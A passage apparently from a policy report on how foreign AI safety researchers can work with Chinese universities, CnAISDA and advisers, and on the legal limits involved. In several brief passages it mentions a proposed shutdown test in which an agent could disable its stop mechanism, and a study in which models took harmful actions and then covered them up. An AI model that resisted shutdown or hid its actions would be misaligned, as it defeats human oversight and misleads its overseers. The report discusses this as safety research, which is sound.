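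Her deputy, Xiao Qian, also writes for foreign readers. In April 2025 she called for the United States and China to rebuild trust so they could address AI's existential risks. In May 2026, around the time of President Trump's visit to China, she criticised the idea of an "AI race". The newsletter *AI Safety in China* included her article in a collection of expert views and noted that such views help shape the Chinese debate but are not government policy.

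CISS is much more clearly connected to diplomacy than to domestic regulation. It would be a sensible place to discuss how two governments should warn each other about an AI agent that has escaped its developer's control, but there are more direct ways to discuss the wording of TC260's mandatory agent standard.

### Andrew Yao's institutes

Andrew Yao is the adviser to approach with technical work. He is China's only Turing Award winner and runs Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, whose "Yao Class" trains many of China's best computer scientists, and the university's newer College of AI. He also chairs I-AIIG's academic committee.

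His institutes now work on safety testing. In July 2026 Yao opened a workshop in Shanghai by presenting his team's progress on safety benchmarks and automating the evaluation of frontier models, according to I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). He named three main risks: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means people think less well as they come to rely on AI. Xu Wei, the deputy director of the older institute, then gave a talk on safety benchmarks.

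A shutdown test would fit this work closely, especially if it gave agents long tasks. Yao also told the workshop that shared standards and reproducible evaluations build trust. Xu is probably a more realistic first contact than Yao, who is very well known and must receive many requests.

Yao has given the bluntest warnings of anyone at Tsinghua. At the 2024 World AI Conference he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans, and said that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". In June 2025 he warned that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people.

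Yao's documented link to the leadership is a public letter from Xi in 2024 praising his scientific work. The letter shows that the leadership regards him highly, but it is not evidence that Xi shares his views on extinction. Xue has formal advisory posts in AI governance, while Yao's influence seems to rest more on his scientific reputation and former students.

### Peking University

Peking University is a founding member of the China AI Safety and Development Association. Two of its professors have clear links to policy. Gao Wen led the Politburo's 2018 study session, and Huang Tiejun was the head of BAAI in 2024. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, from the newsletter Logogram, lists Huang among the Chinese scientists who have spoken most about the risks.

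Both men have held important posts outside the university, which may explain their influence better than their professorships do. Gao was even listed as an academic member of Tsinghua's I-AIIG in 2025. A foreigner who meets a Peking University professor should ask what other positions they hold, since the useful connection may be at another institution.

In alignment research, which tries to make AI systems follow human intentions, the most visible group is Yang Yaodong's at the university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yang and his student Ji Jiaming wrote *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* (2023), one of the field's standard overviews, which treats controllability as one of four aims of alignment. Their many co-authors included Gao and researchers at Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Southern California.

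The survey shows that the group is open to foreign co-authors and that at least one of its collaborators has briefed China's leaders. There is little evidence that the group itself has influenced a rule or standard. Singer and colleagues treat surveys like this one as a sign that China's technical work on safety was growing by 2023, a claim about research rather than regulation.

The evidence of Peking University's influence is even thinner for AI law and governance. Groups at the China University of Political Science and Law and the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences each wrote one of the two best-known expert drafts of an AI law. Peking University has a leading law school, and its scholars may well advise ministries through commissioned reports that outsiders never see. But without a named report, committee seat or draft, a foreign researcher can't assume that a law professor there has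 any particular influence on AI rules.

For now, Peking University is a good place to look for a technical co-author. Tsinghua is the safer choice for someone who mainly wants officials to hear their advice.

### What foreigners can do

Foreigners can do more at these universities than at any standards committee, and most of it doesn't require a Chinese legal entity.

| Activity | Who can take part | Evidence or recent case |
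|---|---|---|
| Schwarzman Scholars, Tsinghua | Graduates aged 18 to 28 with good English | About 80% of students come from outside China |
| Yenching Academy, Peking University | Graduates with good English | Offers a master's degree in China studies |
| I-AIIG's youth bootcamp | Young people from any country; check each year's conditions | Has brought together participants from around the world |
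| Closed workshops | Invited guests | More than 70 people attended in Shanghai in July 2026 |
| Joint events | Organisations that I-AIIG accepts as partners | The Simon Institute co-hosted a UN side event in July 2026 |
| Co-authored papers | Anyone with a willing co-author | The 2023 alignment survey and the 2024 *Science* article |
| Visiting or postdoctoral posts | Depends on the host; ask about nationality and funding | I-AIIG has research and postdoctoral fellows |
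| Academic membership | Very senior scientists, by invitation | Stuart Russell at I-AIIG |

Schwarzman Scholars is a funded one-year master's programme in global affairs, taught in English. Xue is dean of the college that runs it. The programme suits someone early in their career who wants to understand Chinese institutions and get to know people in Beijing. It gives students no role in policymaking, and an experienced researcher with a finished test would gain little from spending a year on it. The same goes for Yenching.

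Visiting fellowships could suit such a researcher better but are harder to plan. Universities usually arrange them through a host professor, so the first step is to find one who wants to work on the same problem. The applicant can then ask about the invitation letter, visa, funding and access to computers.

The July 2026 workshop was closed to the public, but its guests included members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. A researcher who is already going to Shanghai for the World AI Conference could ask I-AIIG for an invitation, either directly or through their country's science attaché.

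Joint events are a good option for small organisations. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a non-profit think tank, co-hosted the event with I-AIIG at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. I-AIIG also held a session in New York that September, during the UN General Assembly. Meetings like these let foreigners work with Tsinghua without travelling to China, though few of the Chinese officials who write domestic rules are likely to attend.

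Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is the only foreigner discussed here with something like a formal position. I-AIIG's *Academic Members* listed him in 2025 alongside Yao, Gao and other prominent Chinese scientists. This position probably lets him advise the institute on its research, but it doesn't make him an adviser to the Chinese government.

A joint paper is the most practical choice for most researchers. It takes only a willing co-author, and it produces a public text that the Chinese partner can translate, summarise or attach to an internal report. Experiments carried out in China may need an ethics review first. According to Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown’s CSET*, draft rules on these reviews covered universities as well as companies. The Chinese co-author should check whether a review is required before the work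 begins.

Working publicly with these advisers can also draw criticism at home. After the Sanders discussion, Fox News reported criticism of the senator for "cozying up to" Chinese officials, and a *Washington Post* editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. A less famous researcher would attract less attention, but someone who depends on US government funding might prefer a technical workshop to a televised panel.

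### Influence on decisions or a face for foreigners

Some professors may be the easiest for foreigners to meet because the government finds that contact useful. I-AIIG's stated purpose includes supporting China's role in global governance, and Fu and Xiao often write in English. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government's main reason for backing the association these experts helped create was that it wanted China to take part in international discussions.

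Xue also emphasises different things to different audiences. On Capitol Hill he talked about guardrails and shared risks. His speech at a Tsinghua conference, published in Chinese in July 2026 and translated in *Xue Lan on AI Governance* (2026), was mainly about how society could put AI to better use. He compared AI to the early car, which needed roads, insurance and traffic laws before it could change society. He recommended audits, certification and human authority over final decisions, but he didn't mention extinction or loss of control.

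That contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The conference was about the digital economy, while Sanders had asked about existential risk, and most speakers would have adjusted their remarks. I-AIIG also posted about the Sanders event on its English-language website, using the event's title about existential risks. A better comparison would be with what Xue tells the State Council about AI safety, but that isn't public.

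There is some evidence that these advisers have real influence. The committee wrote the 2021 norms for people in China, and published them well before China had an AI safety organisation to present to foreigners. Singer and colleagues also think the Tsinghua-centred group may be influencing the views of China's leaders. They point to the Politburo's study session in April 2025, which called for systems to monitor AI risks, give warnings and respond to emergencies.

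However, Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo at that session, works at Xi'an Jiaotong University. Several groups of Chinese scientists had raised similar concerns by then, so the leaders could have heard the idea from any of them.

Officials who want to know what foreign experts think need an adviser who meets those experts regularly, and a professor who brings back good information may be invited to advise more often. Xue probably has some influence on principles and general direction, but less on the technical details of a standard. Fu's experience matters most in diplomacy. Yao can give a technical idea prestige, but someone else would have to get it written into a rule.

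A foreign researcher can learn a little more by making a specific request. If Xu Wei's team agreed to run the shutdown test, the researcher could ask Xue or a colleague to send a two-page Chinese summary of the results to the people drafting the agent standard. An adviser who knows which office should receive it, and offers to send it, probably has a role beyond meeting with foreigners. If the adviser responds only with a polite invitation to next year's forum, that is harder to interpret.

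## The China AI Safety and Development Association

Tsinghua's Xue Lan and Andrew Yao also help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight Chinese institutions that represents China to foreign AI safety institutes. The network began work in February 2025, after foreign experts had advised China to create its own safety institute. CnAISDA is the best-documented case of an outside idea leading to a new Chinese institution for AI safety.

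### How an idea from abroad became a Chinese institution

The British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, England. China signed the summit's declaration, which supported an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier safety. But China was not among the countries that agreed in Seoul the following May to link their institutes, according to *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

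Singer and colleagues saw no sign that China might found an institute until BAAI's conference in June 2024. Several Chinese panelists there welcomed the idea in response to comments from Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

In Sheehan's account, the linked institutes, by then known as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, were due to hold their first meeting in the United States in November, and China didn't want to be left out. Foreign AI policy experts told the Chinese side that it would need an institute even to be considered for an invitation. Chinese scientists and policy experts who cared about safety then began pressing their government to create one.

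Through the late summer and autumn, parts of the bureaucracy competed to control the new body. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. In September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This is the literal translation of the association's Chinese name, which was therefore in use about five months before the launch. Forming a network spared the government from choosing among the competing institutions.

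The international network met in San Francisco in November 2024 without China as a member, though some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting. CnAISDA held its launch event on 11 February 2025, alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. By then the US government was losing interest. The director of the American institute had resigned shortly after President Trump took office, and cuts to the US aid agency endangered $3.8 million of the $11 million that the United States had promised the network.

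### How strong the evidence is

Singer, Elmgren and Guest based their history on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. Sheehan's account is a footnote based largely on what people told him, but it contains the most important detail, that foreigners presented an institute as a condition for an invitation. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because Sheehan works at the same think tank as Singer and commented on drafts of the 2025 paper. He doesn't name the foreigners who gave the advice, and people who campaigned for an institute have some reason to exaggerate their part.

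Just before the launch, DigiChina could not determine why China had missed the San Francisco meeting. Observers suggested bureaucratic friction, the organisers' preference for like-minded countries, or Chinese officials' fear that they would announce an institute and still not be invited. Sheehan's account is compatible with all three explanations.

The foreign advice probably mattered, but it wasn't the only cause. Some people took the Third Plenum's July 2024 call for oversight of AI *anquan* as a sign that China's leaders might make frontier safety a priority.

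Unlike most researchers, the foreign experts could also offer the prospect of an invitation the Chinese government wanted. Even so, China adopted only part of the foreign model. The original institutes were government offices that tested AI systems, while the Chinese version mainly talks to foreigners. A researcher who takes a proposal to Beijing should expect similar changes and decide in advance which part must be kept. For a shutdown test, that is probably the step where an AI agent could finish its task by disabling the stop mechanism.

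### The eight members

Singer and colleagues divide the members into academic institutions, government-backed research centres and research groups within MIIT, the industry ministry. Each member continues its own work.

| Member | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The association's address and telephone number, and many of its leading experts |
| Peking University | Research on alignment |
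| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi's work on AI ethics, governance and safety |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Conferences and model evaluations |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Tests for severe risks and a framework for managing them |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Technical safety research under Andrew Yao |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Safety tests and voluntary commitments for companies |
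| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Possibly coordination and support, or a voice for industrial development |

The Qi Zhi Institute is the least known of the technical members. Its researchers and Xu Wei of Tsinghua contributed to a study that ran 14,400 simulations with 12 leading models in situations such as wars and pandemics. Many models took harmful actions on their own and then tried to cover them up, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Models that were better at reasoning were often more dangerous. The group would have much to discuss with researchers interested in agents that resist shutdown.

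Unlike the network's other members, CCID has had little to do with AI safety. It belongs to MIIT and coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the Chinese semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues could only guess at its role. CCID also provides services to the military industry, which a foreign university would want to know before signing anything with the network as a whole.

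In February 2025 the association's website listed ten experts but no director. By October it listed leaders including Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT, Xu Wei and Zeng Yi, according to Elmgren and colleagues. Fu Ying, a former diplomat now at Tsinghua, has been the main public spokesperson. Zhou may be the most useful contact among them for someone interested in domestic rules, because he also chairs WG9.

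### Zeng Yi and the Beijing institute

Zeng Yi helped build the association, but his own organisation, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), wasn't among the eight members. It opened in September 2024, during the contest over a national institute. Singer and colleagues compare it to a safety institute for the city of Beijing and say it appears to test Chinese models. According to a description from Beijing Normal University, it also shares its work with other cities and provinces. It may have begun partly as a bid for the national role, since Zeng had announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June.

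Zeng is unusually well connected abroad. He signed the 2023 statement by the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He has briefed the UN Security Council and contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which Yoshua Bengio led. According to Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng*, he also directs a Beijing laboratory on safe AI and "superalignment", the problem of keeping control of systems more capable than people. He sits on the science ministry's AI governance committee with Xue.

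For a foreign researcher, Zeng may be a better partner than the association. The report he led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, an event close to the main regulator, is finished, and nobody seems to have worked with CnAISDA on anything comparable. Zeng also gives public talks, including one in November 2025 at Peking University's Yenching Academy (Yenching Academy, *Zeng Yi*). Anyone hoping for a post at the Beijing institute would have to ask whether it takes foreigners.

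### Staff, legal status and power to test models

The British institute, now called the AI Security Institute, started with an annual budget of £50 million and has had more than 100 full-time staff. As far as Singer and colleagues could tell, CnAISDA had no budget, staff or research team of its own in June 2025, and Elmgren and colleagues reported no change that October. CnAISDA is more like the Canadian, French and Indian institutes, which are also networks of existing organisations. France and India didn't mention losing control of advanced AI when they announced their institutes, whereas CnAISDA has emphasised catastrophic risks from the start.

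The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and is part of the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI can't stop a company from releasing a model, as Asia Society points out. So CnAISDA isn't unusual in lacking legal power over developers. It differs from CAISI mainly in having to rely on its members, while CAISI has its own evaluators and regular access to models.

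Being part of a government also has drawbacks. In April 2026 the White House forced out CAISI's new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations for a time. An association outside the government might be a little freer to publish unwelcome results, though most of its members depend on the state for money.

### Whether the association belongs to the NDRC

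Sheehan writes that the association isn't formally part of the government, but that he and others "were told" it is under the NDRC, the planning agency. Singer and colleagues had earlier named the NDRC as a possible backer but could not confirm it.

The best public evidence is a July 2025 statement by the NDRC's Huo Fupeng that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI called this the first public confirmation by an official. In the remarks it quoted, Huo did not say which part of the government had helped. His statement is consistent with the NDRC overseeing the association but does not prove it, since Shanghai's executive vice mayor spoke at the same event and that is not taken as proof that the city runs the association.

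The claim is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. It's unclear what being "under" the NDRC would involve. The agency might direct the association's work, approve its main events or only have sponsored its creation. A researcher who gives the association a paper can't be sure that anyone at the NDRC will see it.

### What the association has done

I-AIIG's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) reports that the launch in Paris drew more than 60 experts and over 150 registrations. Tegmark argued for testing powerful models against safety standards before release. Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, said coordination among the leading powers matters more for the risk of losing control of AI than for deepfakes, and called for a global network of safety institutes.

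The association also presented a six-point initiative in English and Chinese, and the two versions differ in ways that matter to safety researchers. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese version calls for early warning about such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. It also proposes a global expert group on identifying risks and on testing and evaluation, while the English version mentions only "assessment". Someone offering the association a new test would be better off quoting the Chinese version.

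Its first big event after Paris was a three-hour session at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in July 2025, the first time one of the conference's main sessions had focused explicitly on safety. The speakers included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the American computer scientist David Patterson. The session also produced a revised version of the safety commitments that CAICT promotes. The revision added a promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and exchange good practices for assessing risks. But it also removed references to AI agents and robots from the commitment on frontier risks, and left those risks unspecified.

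At WAIC in July 2026, the association organised the closed workshop at which Yao described his team's work on safety testing. Xue spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model", presumably a scale for rating how well organisations handle safety. Participants also discussed how countries might recognise one another's standards and what safety institutes should do, according to I-AIIG.

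CnAISDA has no publicly known joint test, paper or research project with a foreign safety institute. Individual members have had more contact. Singapore worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and the British institute had approached Chinese organisations before the association existed. Although the association can't take credit for these links, they could help it find partners.

### What foreigners can do there

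Foreigners can attend and speak at the association's events. All eight members are Chinese, and no foreigner is known to hold a seat. The association seems to have no staff posts for foreigners to apply for and no research fund for joint projects. A foreign researcher who wants a visiting post or a co-author has to approach Tsinghua, Peking University or another member directly.

Tsinghua is also the practical contact for the association's events. A short email to its I-AIIG, which helped host both the Paris launch and the 2026 workshop, is more likely to get an answer than a general request to the association. It would help to mention a finished result, because most of the main talks at the 2026 workshop presented a method of evaluation.

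The association may be most useful to researchers at foreign safety institutes, because it gives them an official counterpart to write to. Its name is of little help to an independent researcher or a small non-profit, except perhaps when an employer wants to know that a meeting has some government approval.

### Diplomacy abroad and influence at home

There is a good case that CnAISDA is mainly a diplomatic front. China created it when membership of an international network was at stake, gave it an English-only website and apparently provided no money for research. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues call it the leadership's "passport" to international discussions.

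China also has a newer, larger body for AI diplomacy, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries founded in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. It hasn't clearly replaced CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance, although Geopolitechs had predicted it would. None of the founders named in China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which include Russia, Brazil and Pakistan, were among the first ten members of the international network of safety institutes. CnAISDA held its workshop two days after the signing and, according to I-AIIG, will continue to represent China in exchanges with safety institutes. The new organisation can deal with governments while the association deals with scientists, though officials may now give the association less attention.

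The more hopeful view is that the association strengthens the position of worried experts in China. Its best-known leaders were warning about catastrophic risks well before it existed. Having a title as representatives of China may help them get meetings with officials or justify spending time on the subject. Singer and colleagues expect most of the association's influence to come through its members in this way. They cite the Politburo's study session on AI, held two months after the association's launch, as a possible sign of its influence.

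China's leaders had begun talking about AI risks before the association's launch in Paris. In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang, one of the Party's top seven leaders, called uncontrolled competition in AI a "gray rhino", meaning a likely but neglected danger. Two weeks after the launch, the government published a revised national emergency plan that listed AI safety among the risks to monitor. Officials had probably been drafting the plan for months. Yao, Xue or Zeng may have influenced these decisions as individual advisers, but the association can't take much credit for them.

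Singer and colleagues wrote that a harder test would be whether the association could turn its success in Paris into changes in domestic policy, such as rigorous safety evaluations of Chinese frontier models. In October 2025 the same three researchers found that it had taken little substantive action on global risks. Sheehan wrote in 2026 that it was unclear whether the association had any power beyond that of its members. The evidence for its diplomatic role is therefore much stronger than that for its domestic influence.

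A foreign researcher could still make use of the association's diplomatic role. The association wants to work with foreign safety institutes but has no joint technical project with them. A shutdown test would be a modest first project. Xu Wei's team at Tsinghua and a foreign institute could run the test on the same open models and compare results, so neither side would have to share an unreleased system. The association would then have a joint project to announce at the next WAIC.

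## Legal limits on contact, in China and abroad

If Tsinghua and a foreign institute ran a shutdown test together, they would have to follow Chinese law, the law of the institute's country and perhaps US export controls. Most conversations and joint papers on AI safety are lawful under all of these. Legal trouble is more likely when someone sends unpublished technical material to China, pays for work there or asks a Chinese colleague for information that isn't public.

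It makes sense to do the checks in this order, because a researcher can finish the first three without taking up a Chinese colleague's time:

1. Search the US Entity List for the Chinese institution.
2. List everything that would change hands, and mark what is already public.
3. Ask the employer and the funder about their rules on work with China.
4. Find out whether a foreign non-profit would organise or pay for anything in China.
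5. Drop any request for confidential information, and plan how to handle personal data.
6. Ask the Chinese partner which approvals they need, and leave time for them.

### The Entity List and BAAI

The Entity List names organisations that the US government considers a risk to its national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send these organisations items that often need no licence for other recipients. The Bureau of Industry and Security added BAAI to the list on 25 March 2025. It justified the decision in *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) by stating that BAAI and another Beijing organisation had sought American items to support China's military modernisation, and had developed large AI models and advanced chips for defence.

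BAAI criticised the decision and asked to be removed, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025). Removal will be hard to get because it requires a unanimous vote by a committee of US departments, while adding an organisation takes only a majority. Still, Graylin and colleagues report that removal from US lists was the most frequent Chinese request at the 2026 World AI Conference, so some removals could become part of a diplomatic deal.

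BAAI's entry requires a licence for every item subject to the US Export Administration Regulations, and applications face a presumption of denial. The regulations cover goods, software and technical information that are in the United States or originated there, wherever they are now. The entry also covers some products made abroad with American technology. A German researcher who forwards a colleague's unpublished American code to BAAI could therefore need a US licence.

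The regulations generally don't apply to published information that anyone can obtain and pass on, such as a paper or an open code repository. They also exempt the results of fundamental research, meaning research whose results researchers ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no commercial or national-security restrictions. The researcher must intend to publish the results, and a sponsor's right to veto publication can remove the exemption.

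| Contact with BAAI | Does it need a US licence? |
|---|---|
| Discussing AI policy or published papers | No |
| Giving a talk on published work | No |
| Posting an open-source test that BAAI downloads | Generally no |
| Emailing BAAI unpublished American code | Yes, unless it is fundamental research that the sender intends to publish |
| Shipping BAAI a laptop from the United States | Yes |

Organisations sometimes restrict more than the law requires. After the United States added Huawei to its Entity List in May 2019, IEEE stopped Huawei's staff from reviewing papers for its journals. It reversed the decision within days, once the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

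The other bodies need separate searches. In January 2025, a rule in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, added Zhipu and several affiliates to the list. The rule's stated reason, reproduced by FR Tracker, was that their AI research advanced China's military modernisation. Zhipu has since helped Concordia AI write a safety framework, so an organisation can be a good partner on safety and still be on the list. In September 2025, another rule, available on the US government site govinfo, added one centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which is a reason to search for the exact institute rather than only the academy.

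| Body | Position on the Entity List |
|---|---|
| BAAI | On the list since March 2025 |
| Zhipu | On the list since January 2025 |
| SenseTime, which shares some staff with Shanghai AI Laboratory | On the list since October 2019 |
| Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, which tested agents with China Mobile | On the list since December 2020 |
| Tsinghua, Peking University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT | No known entry |
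| TC260 and CnAISDA | No known entry, but check which member would receive the material |

A listing of Tsinghua or Peking University would have been major news, so we would probably know about it. A listing of CAICT or the Shanghai laboratory could more easily have been missed. CnAISDA needs particular care because BAAI is a member and would receive any unpublished code sent to the whole network. In 2025 the United States extended its restrictions to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026. Anyone dealing with a subsidiary should check whether the extension is back in force.

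### Employers, funders and researchers outside the United States

Lawful contact can still break an employer's or funder's rules. NASA can't fund joint work with Chinese institutions without special permission, and Florida restricts its public universities' partnerships with them. Applicants for US federal research grants generally have to disclose foreign positions, even an unpaid visiting post at Tsinghua. Private foundations set their own conditions, and some may want to approve any transfer of money or material to China.

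Britain and the EU have no direct equivalent of the Entity List. A British or EU researcher can therefore usually send BAAI unpublished code that contains nothing American, unless it falls under British or European export controls. Those controls cover emailed technical information as well as goods. They exempt public information and basic scientific research, but the research exemption is narrower than the American one because it excludes work with a mainly practical aim. A safety test designed for regulators may well have such an aim.

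Since 2022 Britain has also been able to require a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items intended for military use in China. British universities can ask the government's Research Collaboration Advice Team for help. An American working in London must follow British rules and some US ones, including limits on helping with weapons or foreign military intelligence.

Researchers who bring a proposal home from China and lobby their own government for it at a Chinese institution's request may have to register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act in the United States or the Foreign Influence Registration Scheme in Britain.

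### When a foreign non-profit organises or pays

China's law on foreign non-profits, in force since 2017, applies to foundations, think tanks and similar organisations from outside the mainland. According to the Beijing police's English translation, such an organisation must register an office in China or file each temporary activity with the police. Otherwise it may not carry out activities in China or pay anyone there to do so on its behalf. The translation is of the 2016 text, which the legislature amended in November 2017, according to NPC Observer's *Managing the Activities of Overseas Non-Governmental Organizations in Mainland China*, so it is best to have a lawyer check the current Chinese version.

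For a small safety organisation, filing a temporary activity is more realistic than opening an office. A Chinese partner must do the filing, and it can be a government body, a public institution such as a state university, or a social organisation. Companies, including start-ups, aren't permitted partners.

The partner must submit the documents 15 days before the activity starts, including proof that the foreign organisation legally exists, a written agreement, and evidence of costs and funding. The activity can last up to a year, and all the money must go through the partner's bank account. The two organisations must report to the police within 30 days of finishing.

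Suppose a US foundation wants to pay a Tsinghua student $5,000 to translate and run a safety test. If it pays the student directly, it may be illegally financing an activity in China. Police could confiscate the money and, in serious cases, detain the people responsible for up to 10 days. The student would face the same penalties for knowingly taking part, and the foundation could lose the right to work in China for five years. The foundation should instead ask Tsinghua to file the project and receive the money.

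Universities have more freedom. The law exempts exchanges between foreign and Chinese schools, academic organisations and institutes of natural science or engineering, which fall under other state rules. A joint test by Berkeley and Tsinghua would probably qualify, but a policy think tank from abroad can't count on this exemption.

The law also forbids foreign non-profits to engage in or finance "political activities" but doesn't define the term, so organisations that hope to influence policy can't be sure what is allowed. Answering a public consultation or presenting a test at a Chinese institute's invitation is probably safe, because the Chinese side has asked for advice. Paying Chinese scholars to campaign for a new law would be much riskier.

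### Espionage and state secrets

A person can commit espionage under Chinese law without any link to a foreign intelligence agency. The definition in China Daily's *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) covers stealing, spying out or illegally buying state secrets, as well as any other "document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". NCSC (2023), the US government's counterintelligence centre, warned that such undefined terms could create legal risks for academics and researchers. The wording is broad enough to include some AI research, although NCSC, as an intelligence body, has reasons to be cautious.

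State security officers can inspect phones and laptops with approval from a city-level office. They can question someone for up to 24 hours in complex cases and can have a suspect of any nationality stopped at the border. According to China Daily's text, espionage that falls short of a crime carries up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or more if the person made a large profit.

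State secrets can concern science and technology, the economy or major government decisions, according to NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024). Documents containing them are supposed to carry a mark. Chinese institutions have to review information for secrets before releasing it, so a co-author's university may want to see a joint paper before publication.

"Work secrets" are harder to recognise. They are official information that isn't a state secret but could do some harm if it leaked. The law firm WilmerHale worried in *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) that the term could include information from ordinary research. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* takes the more relaxed view that it mainly concerns government staff. Even if that is right, those staff can get into trouble for sharing such information.

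A member of TC260's working group might offer to forward an unpublished draft of the agent standard. The draft would be very useful to a foreign researcher with a shutdown test, but the researcher should decline it unless the member has permission to share it. It is safer to ask a question the member can answer without the draft, such as how long companies could reasonably spend on a shutdown test.

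### Surveys and shared datasets

Since 2004 China has required foreign organisations and individuals to run surveys there through a licensed Chinese institution. Social surveys also need approval from the statistics authorities. A foreigner who emails a questionnaire to Chinese AI engineers may therefore be breaking the rules. A casual conversation isn't a survey, but 40 structured interviews about AI risk might count as one, so the Chinese partner should check first.

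Names, email addresses and identifiable answers are personal information under Chinese law. To send this information abroad, the partner generally has to tell participants who the recipient is and get their separate consent.

Rules from March 2024 made small data transfers easier. Data from academic cooperation can leave China without a special procedure if it contains no personal information and no "important data", meaning data that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Most organisations can also send ordinary personal information on fewer than 100,000 people a year without a special procedure. Sensitive details, such as health records, need a standard contract or certification even for small numbers of people, and important data needs a security assessment by the CAC.

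Logs from a shutdown test should cause few problems if the agent works with invented users and files. Real conversations with a Chinese chatbot would need much more care. Since April 2025, the United States has also restricted transfers of large sets of Americans' sensitive personal data to China, even with names removed.

### Approvals for Chinese researchers

Whether a Chinese scientist can accept an invitation depends on their job. Staff with access to state secrets need approval to go abroad, and this restriction can continue for a time after they leave the post. Public universities usually have their own rules on foreign trips, visitors and joint projects.

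During the pandemic, the legal scholar Mark Sidel reported that officials regularly told Chinese academics to decline foreign invitations. Universities had also adopted highly restrictive rules for approving work with foreign non-profits. Exchange has recovered since then, as the international workshops in Shanghai show, but many of the approval rules may still be in force.

Under newer limits, top AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek need approval before going abroad, according to Bloomberg reports relayed by 吳 (2026) in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. By September 2026 the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives. Bloomberg's sources said it was not a blanket ban and expected the list of people covered to grow.

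The legal basis for these limits is unclear. The *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), translated by Sinocism and in force since 15 September, lets officials stop a Chinese citizen from leaving the country if the person has broken technology export rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Song and Guan, writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that a person's job or employer alone is not enough to stop them from leaving, and that the regulation creates no general system of exit approvals.

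If they are right, the approvals at Alibaba and DeepSeek probably rest on other rules. One possibility is the counterespionage law, which lets the state security ministry stop citizens from leaving if their departure may harm national security, even if they have done nothing illegal. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore thinks the new order gives officials a wide remit too. He said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will know how officials use the order only after some cases.

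A professor will therefore probably find it easier to travel than a DeepSeek engineer, and a meeting in China or online may be easier for both. Online meetings can still raise legal problems, because a conversation or remote access to a computer can count as a transfer of technology. Song and Guan advise key technical staff to check what they plan to share and keep a record of the check. A foreign host can help by sending a precise agenda several months ahead and asking only for published results.

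The order also affects foreign visitors. Whoever writes an invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy, and a false statement on a visa application, such as describing a trip to give a lecture in Shanghai as a holiday, can lead to an entry ban of one to five years.

### How often people get into trouble

Nobody publishes a count of AI researchers who have had legal trouble in China, and there is no well-known case of the authorities detaining a foreigner for work on AI safety. The best-known cases come from other fields:

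- In 2018 China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat who worked for a think tank, the International Crisis Group. It held him for more than 1,000 days, which Canada and many others saw as retaliation for the arrest of a Huawei executive.
- In 2019 the authorities held Nobu Iwatani, a historian at Hokkaido University, for about two months. He had gone to Beijing at the invitation of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.
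- In 2023 they raided several consulting and due diligence firms and detained some of the staff, as WilmerHale notes.
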